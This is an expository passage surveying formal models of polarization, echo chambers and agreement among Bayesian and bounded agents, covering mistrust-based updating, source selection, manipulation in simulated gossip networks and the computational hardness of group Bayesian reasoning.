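Agents who forget nothing can also split into camps if they trust a source less the more they disagree with it. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) starts from the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Most physicians doubt that the infection persists after a short course of antibiotics, while a minority prescribe long courses for it. Both sides want to help their patients and can read the same studies, yet the majority regards the minority as quacks, and the minority suspects its critics of serving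 industry.

Their model adds mistrust to the earlier model of doctors who choose between an old drug and a new one. Every doctor sees every other doctor's results but may doubt that they are genuine. If a colleague reports results *E*, the listener's final credence that *E* really occurred is

P_f(E) = 1 − min(1, *dm*) · (1 − P(E))

Here P(E) is how probable she thought those results were beforehand, *d* is the distance between her credence in the new drug and her colleague's, and *m* measures how quickly mistrust grows with distance. She then averages the credence that she would have if *E* had occurred and the one she would have if it had not, weighting them by P_f(E) and 1 − P_f(E). This is Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence. When *dm* is at most 1, the two steps together simplify to

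new credence = old credence + (1 − *dm*) × (full-trust credence − old credence)

The full-trust credence is what the listener would believe if she accepted the report completely. If *m* = 2 and the two doctors have credences of 0.9 and 0.3, then *d* = 0.6 and *dm* = 1.2. The formula caps *dm* at 1, so P_f(E) = P(E), and the listener's credence does not change whatever her colleague reports. When *m* = 2, two doctors stop influencing each other once their credences are 0.5 apart.

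Doctors who begin closer than that can still end up too far apart to learn from each other. In O'Connor and Weatherall's example, a drug cures either 60% or 40% of patients. An optimist whose credence in the higher rate is 0.6 tries it on ten patients, and seven recover. His credence rises to 0.88. A sceptic at 0.3 would move to 0.68 if she fully trusted his data, but she goes only 40% of the way, to 0.45. If he gets the same result again, she just passes 0.5 and begins to try the drug herself. Another sceptic starts at 0.25 and reaches only 0.36 after the first batch. The optimist is now 0.52 away from her, so she ignores his second batch and everything else he reports while he remains that confident. She keeps prescribing the old drug, so she produces no evidence that could change her mind.

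O'Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations at each of many settings, with groups of 2 to 20. Overall, 50% of groups polarised, 40% agreed on the better option and 10% on the worse one. These shares depend on the chosen settings, and a single holdout was enough for a group to count as polarised. Greater mistrust produced more polarisation and more false beliefs, and these two patterns held more generally. Camps are stable only if influence falls to zero at some distance, which under this formula means *m* must exceed 1. At *m* = 1 every group eventually agreed, but took two or three times as long as a group with full trust.

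None of this requires a limit on memory or computing power. The agents use a shortcut because they don't know who is reliable. O'Connor and Weatherall call the shortcut justifiable but do not claim that it is rational. It falls short of exact Bayesian reasoning, since the order of the evidence affects the result. Suppose *m* = 2 and a doctor at 0.5 hears from two colleagues who are both at 0.9. One reports seven recoveries in ten and the other reports three. By Bayes' rule, the reports cancel and leave her at 0.5. Under the mistrust rule, she ends at 0.45 if she hears the better report first and 0.46 if she hears it second, because each report changes how much she trusts the next.

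Trusting everyone is unsafe because some sources mislead. O'Connor and Weatherall give the example of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which the heads of major tobacco firms created in 1954 and which selectively shared misleading results. They suggest distrusting sources whose data persistently differ from most others'. This is harder than checking whether a source shares one's own beliefs, but it need not divide a community of honest researchers.

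### Camps that span unrelated questions

The same kind of mistrust can tie together beliefs that have nothing to do with each other. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, gave agents two or three unrelated questions and let them judge one another on all of them at once. With two questions, the distance between two agents is

*d* = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂²)

Suppose *m* = 1.5 and two agents are 0.7 apart on vaccines but only 0.1 apart on genetically modified crops. If they considered only crops, each would move 85% of the way to the full-trust credence on hearing the other's crop data. If they consider both questions, they are 0.71 apart, so *dm* is 1.06 and they ignore each other's data on crops as well as vaccines.

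In these simulations, every agent hears from every other agent, and no ideology connects the questions. Even so, agents' answers to different questions became more closely correlated than when agents decided whom to trust separately for each question. When a group began with a split over one question, agents tended to divide into the same camps over a new one. Chance determined which camp ended up with the true belief. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that the fixed first belief could equally represent a political party or some other identity.

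Very strong mistrust weakened the correlation between agents' answers to two questions, because groups split into up to four camps, one for each combination. It also generally left more agents with false beliefs, because sceptics ignored the agents who were testing the better option.

All of this depends on agents counting every disagreement against a source. Weatherall and O'Connor note that if agents judged each other by the question where their beliefs were closest, adding questions could only increase their influence on one another.

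### Distrust, repetition and the size of the network

Agents often hear only others' conclusions, so they have to judge a source by how plausible its claims sound. Suppose a source is equally likely to be reliable, meaning right 90% of the time, or to be guessing, meaning right half the time. One listener thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, and then the source denies it. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in the claim falls to 63%, and her confidence that the source is reliable falls from 50% to 34%. A second listener, who thought the claim was 20% likely, hears the same denial and becomes 60% confident that the source is reliable. Both reason correctly, but they will react differently to what the source says next.

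Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, separated the effect of judging sources this way from the effect of communication. Some of their agents adjusted their trust according to whether a message fitted their current beliefs. Others always assumed that a source was right 66% of the time. Each agent also had a "shadow" that received the same evidence from the world but never communicated. Hahn and colleagues counted a group as polarised if at least one agent was more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and at least one was more than 99.9% sure that it was false.

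Shadows with fixed trust never polarised. Judging sources by agreement produced some polarisation even without communication. Communication increased polarisation both among agents with fixed trust and among those that judged sources by agreement. The two effects could reinforce each other, and polarisation increased with network size.

Camps can therefore form without distrust. The fixed-trust agents were instead limited by treating every source as independent, because tracking how sources influence one another takes too much computation. A tight cluster of neighbours could keep confirming its own view, which is the mistake that naive averagers make. Each run lasted only 50 steps, so these simulations are better evidence of how camps form than of how long they last.

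Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch (2018), in *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers*, also found that larger networks were more prone to splitting into lasting camps. Their agents estimate a number whose true value is 0.5 and listen only to others whose estimates are close enough to their own. An agent that finds agreement becomes more confident and then accepts a narrower range of views. In a large network, even an agent with an extreme estimate can usually find others who share it.

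Madsen and colleagues tried to break up these groups by broadcasting the true value to everyone every 5, 10 or 20 steps. More frequent broadcasts left fewer agents with extreme beliefs. But the broadcasts had less effect over time, as agents became more certain, and some agents never corrected their estimates. Adding agents who deliberately shared their views with others who disagreed did little. When these agents made up 20% of the population, the similarity of linked agents' beliefs fell by only about 2%.

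Madsen and colleagues are generous in describing their agents as error-free, because the agents choose their sources by agreement and then treat that agreement as fresh evidence. The agents' confidence formula also uses the true distribution of the evidence, which no real agent would know. The model lets agents stop listening partly because finite agents cannot keep re-examining every question, so it also assumes bounded agents. In Nguyen's terms, the resulting groups are closer to epistemic bubbles than to echo chambers, because their members drop their links to outsiders and fully trust everyone they still hear.

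### Reading the same evidence differently

Exact Bayesians with unlimited memory can also polarise if they disagree about what the evidence means. For example, two doctors might each give a drug a 50% chance of working. They know that a blood marker will fall in 70% of patients if the drug works and 30% if it doesn't, or the other way round. The first doctor is 90% sure that a 70% rate would mean the drug works, while the second is 90% sure it would mean the drug doesn't work.

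They then watch an endless series of patients, and the marker falls in 70% of them. Both doctors come to predict the same results for future patients, but the first is now 90% sure that the drug works, and the second is 90% sure that it doesn't. They agreed before they saw any data, and more data of the same kind will not make them agree again.

Much smaller differences can have the same effect. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) reviews a 2016 result by Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz, who showed that agents can still disagree substantially after seeing unlimited data, even when their uncertainty about how the evidence relates to the truth is vanishingly small.

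For example, suppose both doctors are almost certain that the marker will fall in about 70% of patients if the drug works and about 30% if it doesn't. The true rate turns out to be 50%, which both had thought extremely unlikely whether or not the drug works. If the first doctor thought this rate was ten times more likely if the drug works, and the second thought it was ten times more likely if it doesn't, they end up 91% and 9% confident that the drug works. Their beliefs now depend on the ratio between two tiny probabilities, which neither had much reason to think about beforehand.

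Danenberg's result concerns agents who agree completely on what the evidence means. On a question with two possible answers, the same evidence cannot move such agents' beliefs in opposite directions, because it multiplies both agents' odds by the same factor. A 2013 theorem by Sandeep Baliga, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff extends this to questions with any finite number of ordered answers. Danenberg shows that the agents' beliefs can move in opposite directions when they consider several questions together.

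In his example, agents L and H want to know whether a liberal policy is best on the economy and on immigration. They then learn that the same kind of policy is best on both issues, but not which kind.

| A liberal policy is best on | L before | L after | H before | H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both issues | 37.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 25% |
| The economy only | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Immigration only | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
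| Neither issue | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 75% |
| The economy, in total | 62.5% | 75% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Immigration, in total | 62.5% | 75% | 37.5% | 25% |

L becomes more confident in liberal policies on each issue, and H becomes less confident. Their beliefs move apart because learning that the issues line up rules out the mixed cases, where both agents were undecided between the two issues, and leaves the cases on which they differed most. The order is reversed in Weatherall and O'Connor's model, where mistrust causes beliefs on separate questions to line up.

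The division can be permanent if the public evidence never distinguishes the remaining possibilities. Danenberg proves that when there are two issues with two possible answers each, beliefs can permanently move apart on both only if the evidence shows that the answers are linked but doesn't distinguish the remaining possibilities.

He also proves that agents like L and H cannot move apart on every combination of issues at once. In the table, both double their credence that liberal policies are best on both issues, even as they diverge on each issue separately. A survey that covered one issue at a time would not show this shared increase.

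Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, likewise find that ideally rational agents can polarise even when they share an infinite and growing stream of evidence. All of these cases can arise without bounds on reasoning, from different priors and evidence that leaves part of the question open. The two doctors would need a different kind of evidence to agree again, such as a study showing what the marker measures.

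### Moving apart in a predictable direction

L and H move apart, but neither could have predicted the direction of its own change. Before the news, L thinks there is a 50% chance that the two issues go together. If they do, L's credence in a liberal economic policy will be 75%, and if they don't, it will be 50%. The average is 62.5%, which is L's current credence. A standard Bayesian agent's current credence always equals the average credence it expects to have after seeing the evidence, because an agent that expected to become more confident on average should already be more confident.

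People can often predict that joining a certain social circle or reading certain newspapers will shift their politics, and it does. In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst accepts that people polarise predictably but denies that this makes them irrational. He argues that standard Bayesian assumptions would make such polarisation irrational however much people's background beliefs or trust in sources differed, so he rejects those assumptions.

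His argument relies on ambiguous evidence, which leaves a rational person unsure how confident she ought to be. A word puzzle of the kind he discusses shows how this could work. Someone secretly tosses a fair coin and shows a player a string of letters with gaps. If the coin landed heads, an English word fits the string, and if it landed tails, no word does. A player who finds the word knows the coin landed heads, but one who doesn't has to judge whether the string looks as though a word would fit it.

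Suppose she finds the word half the time when there is one. When she misses it, the string still looks promising, and she ends up with a credence of 2/3 in heads. When there is no word, the string looks less promising, and she ends up at 1/3. Her average credence in heads is

¼ × 1 + ¼ × ⅔ + ½ × ⅓ = 7/12 ≈ 58%

Another player gets puzzles that have a solution only if the coin landed tails. His average credence in heads is 42%. Anyone could have predicted that the two players' credences would diverge, and in which direction.

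Each player still benefits, on average, from trying the puzzle. If error is the squared difference between a player's credence and the truth (1 for heads, 0 for tails), a player who stays at 50% has an error of 0.25. Trying the puzzle reduces the expected error to about 0.08.

One objection is that the first player could do better by examining her own credence. If she notices that it is 2/3, she can infer that she missed a word. If she can't tell a missed word from a string with no solution, she should have a credence of 1/3 in both cases, and her average returns to 50%. The argument therefore works only if her credence responds to clues she cannot fully identify, and if this limited self-knowledge is compatible with rationality. Her search must also be limited, since an agent who could instantly check every word in the dictionary would know that a failed search meant there was no solution.

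Repeating the game creates another difficulty. If the players each solve puzzles for the same 100 tosses and treat the tosses as independent, the first player will typically end up about 97% sure that most landed heads, and the second about equally sure that most landed tails. The first player's expected error on this question is about 0.45, compared with about 0.25 if she had stayed at 50%. The puzzles mislead her about the total even though each one makes her more accurate about a single toss. If she cares about the total, she should subtract the eight or so extra heads she can expect to count.

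## How agents stop hearing and understanding each other

In most of the models so far, the modeller decides who hears whom, but agents with limited attention often have to choose for themselves. A person with time for one newspaper, or a program that can query only one other program before it must act, ignores all other sources. Such choices can isolate agents even when they want only accurate information and have none of the mistrust that divided O'Connor and Weatherall's doctors.

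### Well-informed or well-understood

Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, study agents who can each observe one other agent's opinion per period. One of their examples is a journal editor who chooses referees. A referee's opinion mixes what she found in a manuscript with what she expected before reading it. Suppose she gives the two equal weight and scores the manuscript 6 out of 10. She may have expected a 5 and found evidence for a 7, or expected a 7 and found evidence for a 5. An editor who doesn't know what she expected can't tell from her score what she found.

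In the model, every period brings a new unknown quantity *θ*, such as the quality of the latest manuscript. Before seeing any evidence, agent *j* believes that *θ* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ*ⱼ and variance 1. This mean is *j*'s perspective, which stays fixed and which others cannot see. Agent *j* then receives a private signal *x*ⱼ, equal to *θ* plus noise with variance 1/*π*ⱼ. The number *π*ⱼ is *j*'s expertise. It varies from period to period between a minimum *a* and a maximum *b*, and everyone knows it. By Bayes' rule, *j*'s opinion is

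*y*ⱼ = (*μ*ⱼ + *π*ⱼ*x*ⱼ) / (1 + *π*ⱼ)

An observer *i* can multiply this opinion by (1 + *π*ⱼ)/*π*ⱼ to get *x*ⱼ + *μ*ⱼ/*π*ⱼ. That is *θ* plus noise from two sources: the error in *j*'s signal and *i*'s uncertainty about *j*'s perspective. If *v*ᵢⱼ is the precision of *i*'s belief about *μ*ⱼ (1 divided by its variance), the total variance of the noise is

*γ* = 1/*π*ⱼ + 1/(*π*ⱼ²*v*ᵢⱼ)

The first term shrinks as *j* becomes better informed, and the second as *i* comes to understand *j* better. Each agent observes whoever has the lowest *γ*.

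Suppose expertise ranges from 1 to 2, and an editor can consult either a specialist she has never used or a generalist she knows well.

| | Expertise *π* | Precision *v* | Noise in signal | Noise from perspective | Total *γ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 2 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| Generalist | 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The editor learns more from the generalist, although his signal is only half as precise as the specialist's. If she knew both perspectives exactly, she would choose the specialist.

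The distance between the editor's perspective and a referee's does not appear in the formula. She can easily correct for a referee's extreme standards if she knows what those standards are, so she needs to understand her referees but not to agree with them. These agents are exact Bayesians, except that they look only one period ahead. Their main limit is that they can observe only one opinion at a time.

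### How early choices fix attention

An opinion also reveals something about the perspective behind it. Each time *i* observes *j*, the precision *v*ᵢⱼ rises by

Δ = (1 + *π*ᵢ) / (*π*ⱼ(1 + *π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ))

An editor who knows more about the manuscript learns more about the referee, because she can better guess what the referee saw and attribute the rest of the verdict to the referee's standards. She learns less about a referee with high expertise, because that referee's verdict mostly reflects the manuscript. With expertise between 1 and 2, each consultation adds between 0.25 and 0.75.

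Suppose the editor starts with a precision of 0.3 about everyone. A stranger with the highest expertise then has a *γ* of 1.33. A familiar referee with the lowest expertise has the same *γ* once her precision about him reaches 3, since 1 + 1/3 = 1.33. Beyond that point she will never consult a stranger, however much the stranger knows. She can reach it after four consultations with the same referee, and always does by the eleventh. The editor in the table is already past it, since her precision about the generalist is 5.

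Sethi and Yildiz simulated groups in which each agent had an expertise of 1 or 2, with equal probability, in each period. In groups of three, agents kept both others as long-run sources 82% of the time. In groups of seven, they kept all six others less than 2% of the time. In groups of 15, about 90% of agents ended up with three, four or five sources out of a possible 14.

An agent tries new sources less often as it gains familiar ones. An agent with four familiar sources tries a stranger only when all four are poorly informed, which happens in one period out of 16. An agent takes 15 periods on average to find four sources and 31 to find five. But it takes at most 22 periods on average to get to know one source so well that it rejects all remaining strangers.

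This narrowing increases error only slightly here. Once an agent has learned its sources' perspectives, its expected squared error is 1 divided by the sum of 1, its own expertise and that of its best-informed source. An agent with four sources has an average error of 0.229, compared with 0.225 for an agent with all 14. With a single source, the error is 0.258, or 15% above the minimum. A small circle is almost as good as an open one if somebody in it usually knows about the question. The increase in error would be larger if the circle's members tended to be ignorant of the same things.

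### When history does not matter

Early choices have no lasting effect if even the least-informed source, perfectly understood, is less useful than the best-informed stranger. The familiar source's noise is then 1/*a* and the stranger's is 1/*b* + 1/(*b*²*v*₀), where *v*₀ is the precision with which agents initially know one another's perspectives. Rearranging gives Sethi and Yildiz's condition:

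*v*₀ > *a* / (*b*(*b* − *a*))

With expertise between 1 and 2, the threshold is 0.5. Above it, if every combination of expertise levels keeps some chance of occurring, agents keep consulting everyone from time to time. They eventually learn all the perspectives and can go to whoever knows most. A wider gap between the best and worst informed lowers the threshold, because a stranger can then offer more.

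Below the threshold, chance events can shape the network permanently. If *v*₀ is less than about 0.07 in this example, agents never switch from the first source they consult. Whoever is best informed in the first period becomes the permanent opinion leader, because everyone else consults her first and keeps doing so even in periods when she knows least. She listens only to the agent who was second best informed at the start.

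If *v*₀ lies between 0.07 and 0.25, the group can also separate into closed circles whose members consult only one another. Even agents who start out identical can separate this way, because they learn about the same source at different rates. Suppose *v*₀ is 0.2 and two agents both observe a target with an expertise of 2. One agent also has an expertise of 2, so her precision about the target rises to 0.50. The other has an expertise of 1 and reaches only 0.45. In the next period, the target's expertise drops to 1.4 and a stranger's is 2. The stranger's noise is 1.75 for both agents, but the target's is 1.73 for the first and 1.85 for the second. The first agent therefore stays with the target while the second switches to the stranger, and each becomes more attached to the source she chose.

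Sethi and Yildiz prove that any division into circles of at least two members has a positive probability, though it may be very small. This supports the claim that isolation can arise among such agents, but does not show that it is common.

The circles are bubbles in Nguyen's sense, since their members no longer hear outsiders. They form because strangers are hard to interpret, and strangers stay hard to interpret because members have no contact with them. In this example, a little enforced contact would reopen the circles. Two consultations would raise an agent's precision about an outsider from 0.2 to at least 0.7, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the agent would keep consulting the outsider whenever the outsider was much better informed than the others.

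### Familiar fields, feedback and changing minds

The same mechanism can produce a bias towards one's own discipline. An editor knows more about manuscripts in her own field, so she learns more about a referee when they both judge a manuscript from that field. With the numbers above, each such consultation adds 0.30 to her precision, compared with 0.25 when the manuscript and the referee both belong to another field. Sethi and Yildiz show that she may send a colleague from her own field manuscripts he is poorly qualified to judge. Referees from large fields have a similar advantage, because editors need them more often and come to know them better.

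A patient agent may consult a stranger today to understand her later. But the benefit of doing so falls exponentially with the number of sources the agent already knows, and Sethi and Yildiz find that patient agents also settle on a small set of sources.

Learning the truth afterwards can even increase the attachment. According to Sethi and Yildiz's *Supplement to "Communication with Unknown Perspectives"* (2016), an editor who later learns how good a manuscript was can infer more about the standards of the referee she used, but nothing about the referees she passed over. For a referee with an expertise of 2, the precision of her estimate of those standards rises by 0.5, compared with 0.25 to 0.30 without feedback. But feedback also makes separate circles less likely, because two editors who have consulted the same referees now learn the same things about them.

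The outcome changes if agents also revise their own perspectives. When everyone sees the true state after each period and updates on it, all perspectives approach the same public average. Sethi and Yildiz prove that agents then always end up consulting the best informed. But this can take arbitrarily long, because agents who start with firm enough convictions behave for any given length of time much as if their perspectives were fixed.

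### Curiosity that leads back to agreement

The editor is right that familiar referees tell her more. Agents can also be wrong about which sources are informative, as Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference*, show with a different kind of model. Active inference is a theory of cognition in which agents form beliefs and choose actions so as to reduce the surprise they expect. An agent has an internal model of what causes its observations, and an observation *o* is surprising to the extent that the model gave it a low probability. Exact Bayesian reasoning about the causes often takes too much computation, so the agent holds an approximate belief *Q* about the hidden state *s* and adjusts it to lower a quantity called free energy:

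*F* = *D*(*Q*(*s*) ‖ *P*(*s*|*o*)) − log *P*(*o*)

The term *D* measures how far *Q* is from the exact Bayesian belief, and −log *P*(*o*) is the surprise. Because *D* is never negative, free energy is never lower than the surprise. The agent uses a related quantity to choose actions, favouring those it expects to reduce its uncertainty and lead to observations it prefers.

Such an agent is curious, but it can only seek the information it expects to find. If its expectations are wrong, its curiosity may not lead it to evidence that could change its mind. Albarracin and colleagues use this limit to build a confirmation bias into the agent.

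In this model, agents form a social network and consider two incompatible ideas. At each step, an agent posts one of two hashtags, depending on which idea it believes, and reads one neighbour's post. Agents initially assume that a hashtag matches its author's belief 73% of the time, and that posts are more reliable when the author believes the true idea. An agent that leans towards one idea therefore expects to learn most from neighbours who share its view. Although it can read any neighbour, it chooses these, and their posts strengthen its view.

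The agent may then choose which neighbour to read out of habit rather than curiosity. It keeps a count for each neighbour, which grows when it reads that neighbour. If the counts for three neighbours are 5, 2 and 1, an agent choosing by habit alone has a 5/8 chance of reading the first next, whatever it might learn from the others.

In one test, a single agent had two neighbours. One always posted a hashtag supporting one idea, and the other always posted a hashtag supporting a different idea. This evidence gave the agent no good reason to favour either idea, but with a strong confirmation bias it still became highly certain of one, most likely the one favoured by the neighbour it read first. An agent that expected other people's opinions to change quickly stayed less certain. In this model, such an agent has more reason to check on neighbours it hasn't read lately, because it soon becomes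 unsure what they believe.

Albarracin and colleagues also linked agents into small random networks, mostly of 15. They report that the agents can form echo chambers, that habits make the problem worse, and that agents are very hard to persuade once they become certain. These groups resemble Nguyen's echo chambers more than the editors' circles do, because their members underrate what outsiders could tell them.

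The simulations show that wanting information does not protect an agent that misjudges where to find it. They also show what follows from a confirmation bias, but not why an agent would have one, since the modellers put it there. They cannot show a group settling on a falsehood, because neither idea is true or false in the simulated world.

### Taking attention away from a liar

A manipulator can exploit agents' habit of returning to familiar subjects. *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (Kainz, Sulik and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50 agents who gossip about one another's honesty. Each agent has a fixed tendency to tell the truth. Its reputation consists of the other agents' estimates of that tendency and starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liars shape their claims to fit what they think their listeners already believe, but one lie in ten comes with a visible sign that gives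 it away.

One agent always lies and campaigns for a good reputation. It praises itself to large audiences and privately flatters agents it considers dishonest, who then tend to speak well of it.

Ordinary agents normally choose both whom to talk to and whose honesty to discuss based on how familiar they are with each agent. Someone twice as familiar as another agent is about nine times as likely to come up. Kainz and colleagues compared this with a rule under which ordinary agents chose at random whose honesty to discuss, running 100 simulations for each rule on each of three types of network.

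When acquaintance determined the topics, the liar did best in small-world networks, which consist of tight local groups with short paths between them. Its reputation there often exceeded 0.95. In densely connected networks, its reputation usually ended between 0.5 and 0.95. In ring-like networks, it either did very well or failed badly. With random topics, its reputation fell to around 0.1 in the small-world and dense networks and around 0.2 in the ring-like ones.

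The liar remained as central to the network as before, but it lost its influence because the other agents spent more time discussing one another and so learned whom to believe. In small-world networks, the liar's average reputation fell even when only a quarter of the ordinary agents chose topics at random. Those agents judged the liar most accurately, but the rest also became better at judging it.

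Spreading attention evenly across topics exposes a dishonest agent who campaigns, but it helps one who does not. When Kainz and colleagues replaced the campaigner with an equally dishonest agent who did not campaign, that agent had a better reputation with random topics than with familiar ones, because most agents heard too little about it to move far from their starting estimate of 0.5. The agents discuss only one another's honesty, so the simulation does not show that following a wider range of news would protect people from propaganda.

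### When ignoring a source is correct

An agent that can attend to only one source has to ignore the others, often without losing anything. A source with no expertise is useless however well the agent understands it, because *γ* grows without limit as *π* approaches zero. The agent also loses nothing by ignoring choices that others make after a cascade has begun.

Sticking to one source can also be right when others are well informed. Sethi and Yildiz point out that if expertise never varied, agents who stuck with their first choice would lose nothing, because nobody else would ever know more. Permanently ignoring a source becomes harmful when it may know little about today's question but a lot about tomorrow's. It is also hard to justify if an agent's only evidence against the source is that the two disagree.

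The editor with two referees is right to prefer the generalist if this is her last manuscript, but she may be wrong if more are coming. Consulting the specialist once would raise the noise in the advice on this manuscript from 1.20 to 1.33, but it would reduce the noise in the specialist's later verdicts to about 0.95 whenever her expertise is 2. Whether that is worth the initial loss depends on how many such manuscripts will follow and how much a better judgement of each one is worth.

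## What limits on computation change

Computation is the number of steps an agent can carry out before it has to act. Many agents in the earlier models fail because they are short of something else, such as memory, attention or information.

If agents had unlimited computing power and nothing else changed, the diners who copy one another and the editors who stick to familiar referees would behave as before, because they already calculate exactly. The naive averager would behave differently. She averages opinions because working out the evidence behind them is too hard, and computer scientists have since established how hard it can be.

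### Working out who influenced whom

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a bridge is safe. She has no evidence of her own and thinks both answers equally likely. She listens to two colleagues, each with a private clue that is right 60% of the time. Each colleague also listens to an inspector, whom the observer cannot hear and whose clue is right 80% of the time. In every round, each of them announces the answer they think more likely. Both colleagues first say "unsafe". After hearing an inspector, both switch to "safe".

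The observer can infer that their own clues pointed to "unsafe" and that what they heard pointed to "safe". If they both heard the same inspector, the odds that the bridge is safe are

(0.4 / 0.6)² × (0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.78

which is a probability of 64%. If each heard a different inspector, the odds are

(0.4 / 0.6)² × (0.8 / 0.2)² ≈ 7.11

or 88%. The announcements are identical in the two cases, so the right belief depends on who listened to whom.

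In a larger network, the unseen people also listen to one another, and an announcement may reveal only that at least one of several people had a certain clue. The observer has to consider every combination of clues that could have produced what she heard. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups Is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that lists all the combinations and removes those that the announcements contradict. With 50 people and two possible clues each, the list starts with more than a quadrillion entries.

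They also proved that the problem is NP-hard, which makes a quick method for all networks very unlikely. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, even if finding one takes very long. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

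The proof starts from a puzzle about posting guards at the junctions of a set of corridors, so that every corridor has a guard at one end or both. It is NP-hard to distinguish layouts where guards at 85% of the junctions are enough from layouts where 99.9% is necessary. Hązła and colleagues convert each layout into a network of agents. After two rounds of announcements, one agent should be almost certain of one answer if 85% is enough, and almost certain of the opposite answer if 99.9% is necessary. If that agent could quickly compute the right belief, it could also quickly tell the two kinds of layout apart. Even a rough estimate of the belief is hard to compute, because it would be enough to distinguish them. The problem remains hard when agents announce full probabilities, although doing so prevents cascades.

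A later paper by the same group, *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018), gives a stronger result for the version in which agents announce only the likelier answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, much harder problems too. A typical one is to decide whether a player has a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move that wins. In the networks that Hązła and colleagues construct, longer conversations can encode puzzles with more of these alternating moves and replies.

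Both results concern the worst case, and Hązła and colleagues do not claim that difficult networks are common. An agent can find the right belief quickly if, whenever it hears a colleague, it also hears everyone that colleague hears. The observer of the bridge would have no puzzle to solve if she could hear the inspectors. Agents can also calculate quickly in a variant where the evidence follows normal distributions and they announce their full beliefs.

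Perfect reasoners in this model all end up giving the same answer, or become indifferent between answers, provided that information can travel from anyone to anyone. In large networks with two-way links and continuously varying private signals, that answer is almost certainly right. So when bounded agents in such a network count the same evidence twice and settle on a falsehood, their error comes from limited computation.

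### A short conversation that is hard to calculate

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson proved that two honest, rational people who talk directly can reach agreement in a short conversation. He had expected to find a computational reason why such people disagree, namely that reaching agreement takes too long.

Two agents with a common prior want to estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, and take turns announcing their estimates. Aaronson showed that after at most 1/(*δε*²) messages, their estimates will be within *ε* of each other with probability at least 1 − *δ*. One of his examples is the probability that unchecked global warming will raise sea levels by at least 30 centimetres by 2100. For the agents to agree within ¼ with probability ¾, they need at most

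1 / (¼ × (¼)²) = 64

messages, however much each of them knows about the climate.

The proof relies on a feature of exact reasoning that real conversations lack. If Alice tells Bob that there is a 90% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Bob's estimate was 5%, she should expect him to move to 90% on average. He might end up at 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows. Write *a* for the estimate Alice announces and *b* for Bob's estimate after hearing it. Because Bob's possible estimates average out to *a*, averaging over all states gives

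average of *b*² − average of *a*² = average of (*b* − *a*)²

As long as the two estimates differ by more than *ε* with probability at least *δ*, the right-hand side is greater than *δε*². Each message therefore raises the average square by more than *δε*². The average square cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(*δε*²) such messages.

The agents don't need to send precise numbers. In Aaronson's second protocol, each two-bit message indicates whether the speaker's estimate is higher than, lower than or close to what an outsider would infer from the conversation so far. The number of messages is still of the order of 1/(*δε*²), although his proof allows for a constant of about 3,000, which he did not try to reduce.

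How agents talk can matter more than how much they know. Aaronson constructed cases in which agents who repeat their estimates need nearly 1/*ε*² messages, while a different protocol needs only two. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) reports that agents who keep naming the action they think best may exchange arbitrarily many bits on problems that a better protocol would solve with few.

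Agreement of this kind can be inaccurate. The two people who rolled fair dice agreed immediately, and both were wrong. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition under which agreement is accurate. Roughly, each agent's information must become less valuable as the other's becomes known. The dice violate this condition because one roll is useless alone but gives the answer once the other roll is known.

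A short conversation can still require a huge amount of computation. To interpret Alice's number, Bob has to reconstruct her reasoning after every earlier message. Aaronson's bounded agents approximate this by sampling. Bob draws situations that fit what he knows, then for each of them draws situations that Alice would consider possible, and so on, with one layer for every message. If he draws ten each time, eight layers require about 111 million samples.

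Aaronson's standard is to imitate a perfect Bayesian so closely that an observer could not tell the difference, and ten samples are far too few to meet it. Even with *ε* and *δ* both at ½, his bound exceeds 2^36,864 calls to the agents' basic routines, a number with more than 11,000 digits. The bound doesn't grow with how much the agents know, but nobody could carry out the procedure.

Aaronson nevertheless concludes that complexity is not a fundamental barrier to agreement, and that differences in priors better explain disagreement. The enormous number is only what his own method might need, and he expects better methods. But his result on computation covers only two agents. For larger networks, he bounds the number of messages without showing that agents can work out what to send, so his optimism is compatible with the hardness results of Hązła and colleagues.

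### Agreement without exact reasoning

Agents can often avoid these calculations by settling for less than exact Bayesian reasoning. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) considers a doctor and a predictive model that discuss a new patient each day and learn the outcome after each discussion. Each must make predictions that are calibrated given what the other has just said. Across the cases where the model predicts 70% just after the doctor has said 40%, for example, the event must happen 70% of the time. An ordinary learning algorithm can approximately satisfy this condition by correcting its past errors, without sharing a prior with the doctor or reconstructing the doctor's reasoning.

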